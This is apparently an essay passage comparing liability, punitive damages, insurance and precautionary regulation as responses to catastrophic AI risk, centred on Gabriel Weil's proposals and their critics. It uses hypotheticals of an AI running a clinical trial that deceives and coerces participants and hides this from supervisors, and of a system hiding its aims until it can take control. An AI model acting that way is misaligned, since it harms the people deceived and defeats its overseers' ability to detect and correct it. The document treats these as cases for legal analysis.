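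A suit against an AI developer might be easier to win. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, report that many experts see a non-trivial chance of an existential threat from AI, and that experts generally agree the probability is not zero, though they disagree on its size. A claimant could therefore call on mainstream experts, whereas the collider's opponents had only a small minority of experts on their side. An American claimant could also sue an American company, which would avoid the difficulty the Hawaii court had with a mostly European project.

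Other parts of an AI case would be harder. CERN built its collider in the open over many years, but an AI company can train a dangerous system before outsiders know it exists. An injunction against one company leaves its foreign competitors free to carry on. A judge who took the case would need to decide which tests the developer must run, who should check the results and when work could resume. The judge would in effect be regulating safety without a regulator's staff, and only for the developer being sued.

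### Rules that apply before harm

If courts cannot do this job well, the natural alternative is precautionary measures, which apply before any harm occurs. Wilson proposes an international treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. The treaty would set up a body of experts, regulate scientists, require laboratory safeguards, oversee scientific publication and give the public access to information. When Wilson wrote, only bioengineering seemed to pose an immediate catastrophic risk, while AI was "nowhere near" that level.

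Wilson's treaty would rest on the precautionary principle. As Druzin and colleagues explain it, if delay could have irreversible consequences, states should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. This is nearly the opposite of what happened to Wagner, who lost his case because the danger was uncertain.

The principle does not settle how much precaution to take. Nobody could show that the collider's risk was exactly zero, so a very strict reading would have kept it switched off. In the invented example, a measure that halves the risk prevents $5 billion in expected harm, so it is worth buying at $2 billion but not at $6 billion. If the disaster would cause extinction, $10 trillion is much too low an estimate of the harm, and even the $6 billion measure could be worth buying. A regulator has to make these estimates in advance, often with less information than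 the developer has.

Precautionary rules can also be too vague to matter. Wilson's main examples are two treaties on biological safety. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires countries to control the risks of modified organisms but sets no laboratory safety standards and has no enforcement mechanism. The Cartagena Protocol, which supplements it, requires risk assessments but lets each government decide which risks are acceptable. That may be reasonable for crops, since countries disagree about what is safe to eat. It makes much less sense for an engineered virus, because a lax laboratory in one country could cause a pandemic. Advanced AI would raise the same problem if a system built in one country could cause a catastrophe in all the others.

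Druzin and colleagues think that part of the legal basis for stronger rules already exists. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that states therefore have a duty, under the human right to life, to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Wilson, by contrast, wants states to create new obligations by agreement. An advantage of relying on an existing duty is that nobody needs to negotiate a treaty first. But Rössler also relied on the right to life and was refused without reasons, so such a duty may be difficult to enforce in court even if it exists.

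White and Baum's third claim fits with GCRI's wider work on preventing catastrophes. In the same year as the chapter, Baum published "On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which treats safety as a social challenge because somebody has to motivate developers to choose beneficial designs. The fear of paying damages is one such motive. If it is weakest for the worst outcomes, developers most need other reasons to be careful about those outcomes.

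Another GCRI paper, on catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, models an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it is significantly more intelligent than humans. Baum returned to the subject in 2025 with "Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models", a paper in *Risk Analysis* about the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Such assessments matter more under precautionary rules than under liability, because a regulator has to act on an estimate of the risk, while a court awards damages after an accident has happened.

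Who makes the estimate therefore also matters. CERN's own scientists wrote almost all of the collider's safety reports, which found no danger. Wilson points out that careers, funding and competition with other laboratories can bias people who assess their own work. Nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets melted and released a ton of helium into the tunnel, which shut the machine down for fourteen months. Four engineering reviews had missed the fault. This ordinary accident is not evidence about the risk from black holes, but it shows that the builders' reviews could miss a basic mistake.

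Wilson would make independent risk assessment mandatory for any technology that could cause a global catastrophe. For AI, someone other than the developer would test a system before it could do much damage. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules for their own benefit. A rich developer might welcome expensive tests that its smaller rivals can't afford, and the people best qualified to run the tests may have worked for that developer or hope to. Funding the testers independently and applying the rules only to the most dangerous systems would reduce this problem, but probably not remove it.

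## Proposals to impose liability before a catastrophe

A court could also make a company pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens, while the company can still pay and the courts still function. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system caused a fairly small harm in a way that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would award the victims the usual compensation and add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked. The company would owe the punitive damages even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

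Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures them and they sue. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its behavior until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably couldn't have been sure it wasn't such a system.

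### How large the damages would be

Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In simplified form, the punitive damages equal the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, divided by the probability of a smaller incident that leads to a successful suit.

In the earlier example, a firm with $1 trillion in assets had a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm was $10 billion. If the courts would not survive the catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance of a smaller incident that leads to a successful suit, the punitive damages are $100 billion, which the firm can pay. Its expected payment is now $10 billion, the same as the expected harm. The $2 billion safety measure that halves the risk of catastrophe would cut that payment by $5 billion, so the firm has a good reason to buy it.

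If the chance of a smaller incident is only 0.5%, the damages are $2 trillion and the firm can't pay them. A safety measure that halved the risk of catastrophe would cut the damages to $1 trillion, which would still take everything the firm has. The measure would therefore save the firm nothing unless it also made the smaller incident less likely.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in Noema, describes this limit as a ratio. Punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, but they probably can't deal with the most extreme risks if there are only ten. Extinction is harder still to cover, since the deaths of eight billion people at $1 million each come to $8 quadrillion. The scheme could handle a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which is an expected harm of $8 billion, but a 0.1% chance is an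 expected harm of $8 trillion, which the firm could not pay however likely the smaller incident was.

The full formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the bill among plaintiffs. Each one receives

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

where *N* is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation and *CT* is the total compensable harm that was to be expected. *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected injury would halve that risk, *EP* is 1, and if it would reduce the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this figure over all the compensable harms. A plaintiff whom the system deceived would therefore probably receive more than one who suffered from an ordinary software error.

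If only one kind of incident is possible, with probability *p* and harm *C*, then *CT* is *pC* and the punitive damages total *N/p*, which is the simple rule. Weil doesn't quite follow this rule in an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), where 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total, which is correct only if the smaller incident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total award should have been $20 billion.

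### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

A plaintiff must win to collect punitive damages, and Weil thinks negligence claims against AI developers will often fail. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or needed to make the trip. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released the system. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury.

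Weil therefore proposes that courts treat developing such systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which carries strict liability. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes the same case and adds handling nuclear waste as a precedent. Weil also argues that strict liability encourages developers to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence only requires them to use established ones.

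The third part of the proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up enough capital. This would help with developers that believe their systems are harmless, because the threat of damages has little effect on a developer that never expects to pay them.

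But in Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies now tend to max out at around $10 billion, a tenth of the $100 billion award in the example. Weil would start with a low estimate of the insurable limit and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage. Compensatory damages would cover harms below that limit, and punitive damages would account for the risk of harms above it. The insurance requirement would still make an outsider examine the system before its release, but most of the deterrence against the worst outcomes would have to come from putting the developer's own assets at risk.

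Others would accept a limit on liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors making developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The United States has had a similar system for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps operators' liability and requires them to insure up to the cap. Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the example, with a $10 billion cap, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would cost the firm only $10 million in expectation, even if the courts survived.

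### Catastrophes without a smaller incident

Weil's proposal depends on dangerous systems causing smaller harms before they cause a catastrophe. A capable system with the goal of taking control might behave perfectly until it could succeed. Weil concedes that if developers can be confident such smaller harms are unlikely, they may still take far too much risk, and other policies would be needed.

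Weil replies that the incidents don't have to be common, or in principle even happen, because developers change their behavior when they expect to have to pay. He adds that some systems may attempt a takeover and fail, while others may care only about a narrow goal, like the system running the clinical trial, and not mind being caught once they have achieved it. Both are plausible, but nobody knows how often such incidents would come before a catastrophe.

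Another risk is that developers would work on preventing the incidents instead of the catastrophe. In the example, a firm that reduced the chance of a smaller incident from 10% to 0.5%, and did nothing about the catastrophe, would reduce its expected punitive damages from $10 billion to $5 billion. Halving the risk of catastrophe would save it the same amount. Weil recognizes this danger, and the formula raises the award as incidents become rarer, but that only works until the award exceeds what the firm can pay.

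A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival AI firms jointly cover any damages the liable firm couldn't pay. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. If the liable firm owed $2 trillion but could pay only $1 trillion, its rivals would pay the rest. The plan wouldn't increase the liable firm's losses, since it would be bankrupt either way, but its rivals would have a strong reason to press it to be careful.

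### What courts could estimate, and award

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. American judges considered the danger in the collider case too speculative for a hearing. The damages would also depend heavily on the estimate. If the smaller incident had a 10% chance, a 0.01% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe would give damages of $10 billion, while a 1% chance would give $1 trillion and bankrupt the firm.

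Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, relies on some estimate of how large the risk is. A jury would make its estimate later than a regulator, after a particular system had failed in a particular way. Experts could testify about tests of whether the system could cause a given disaster and how likely it was to do so. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it at the time, without hindsight. Weil thinks juries need only be roughly right on average. That is a fair answer to random error, but less so to very large errors, because the firm can't pay the highest awards, so they don't make up for the lowest.

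A more immediate obstacle is that American law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed compensation. Tesla is appealing the *Benavides* award, in which punitive damages were less than five times its share of the compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, they are 200 times the compensation.

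Weil doesn't expect courts to make this change themselves. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their view. A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning. The statute would also need to fix a gap in the law on deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost by dying, so the law, taken literally, would award no damages for a quick and painless human extinction.

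Weil told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and that "tort reform" usually means making it harder. Weil hopes that if politicians become worried enough to consider banning some AI systems, making developers pay for the risks will look moderate.

### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is the most thorough recent criticism. Ramakrishnan defends negligence and disputes Weil's account of it. Courts can find an activity itself negligent if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk. A British judge said in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer who argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible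 to prevent, and thinks this defense might invite punitive damages under existing law.

Ramakrishnan also relies on the point that negligence encourages more care than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might keep its money after a disaster if it had chosen the safer release.

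This is a strong objection to strict liability alone. It is weaker against Weil's full proposal, because the punitive damages after a smaller incident would depend on how risky the release was. If the chance of such an incident were 10%, the damages would be $100 billion for the safer release and $500 billion for the riskier one. A developer with $900 billion could pay either amount, so it would much prefer the safer release.

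Other objections apply to punitive damages too. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of a lawsuit discourages developers from investigating their own systems, since the results could later show that they knew about a danger. Weil's standard also covers dangers a developer should have known about, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. A developer facing a ruinous award may also have little left to lose, so it might rush ahead with a riskier system in the hope of earning enough to survive.

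Strict liability could also make developers withhold useful abilities. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Weil would subsidize AI's public benefits separately, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking the particular abilities that might get it sued. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song".

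Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a model's behavior alone if the same behavior by a human would be a serious crime or intentional wrong. The clinical trial would probably qualify. But Ramakrishnan, who wrote a 2024 op-ed headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", now concludes that no liability rule is enough for harms that would bankrupt a developer, and that independent parties must have the legal power to check the developer's work beforehand.

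### American bills on developers' liability

American legislators have mostly dealt with harms that chatbots are already accused of causing, such as suicides. The table covers the liability measures that Ramakrishnan lists.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Whether it reaches catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (US Senate, introduced 2025) | Let people sue AI developers in a federal claim based on product liability | Perhaps, but only up to what the developer can pay |
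| California AB 316 (enacted) | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Removes one defense, but does not charge for unrealized risk |
| California SB 243 (enacted) | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots | No |
| Michigan SB 760 (introduced 2025) | Let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue, including for punitive damages | No |
| Florida SB 482 (proposed for 2026) | Let minors and guardians sue companion-chatbot operators for up to $10,000 per violation | No |

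California and New York have also passed laws that address catastrophic risk directly by requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. These laws are precautionary and do not create new liability rules, though the reports might help reveal the smaller incidents that Weil's proposal relies on.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) comes closest to Weil's strict liability. It would make developers strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers others need to run and modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five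 years.

The bill would help the victims of a disaster that killed a few hundred people, because a large developer could afford to pay them. But the institute's summary includes neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for unrealized risks, so the bill would add little deterrence against a disaster that killed ten million. Weil's clinical trial, with 100 people injured, would probably fall below the bill's thresholds. The computing threshold may also become outdated quickly. According to Lawfare's article on shared liability, fixed limits on model size can miss new designs that become dangerous at smaller scales.

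Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. If a terrorist used a model in a failed attempt to make a biological weapon, the people injured might have no claim against the developer, and Weil's punitive damages would not apply. Some have also pushed for a federal moratorium on state AI rules, which Weil opposed in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). A moratorium could block state liability laws before any legislature tried Weil's approach.

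### White and Baum in the later debate

There is little sign that White and Baum's chapter influenced this debate. Weil's Lawfare article and explanation of the formula don't mention it. Weil told Filan that they knew of nobody who had previously proposed using tort law for uninsurable risks, and the only precedent Filan raised was a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. White and Baum don't suggest punitive damages in their abstract, so Weil didn't necessarily overlook a rival proposal.

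Weil's argument fits fairly well with White and Baum's, since both hold that ordinary liability can't deal with a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts. Weil's remedy would require courts to award damages for harm that never happened and legislatures to make insurance compulsory. These changes go far beyond the "minor variations" that White and Baum thought sufficient for present-day robots.

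They may differ over whether liability can still be the main way to prevent a catastrophe. Weil wants it to be the centerpiece of AI policy, while Wilson's work at GCRI favors rules and independent risk assessments that apply in advance. White and Baum's phrase "a greater challenge" is compatible with either view. Compulsory insurance narrows the practical difference, because it is itself a precautionary measure. Weil calls it "a bit of a hybrid", and a regulator would have to decide how much cover each system needed before anyone could deploy it.
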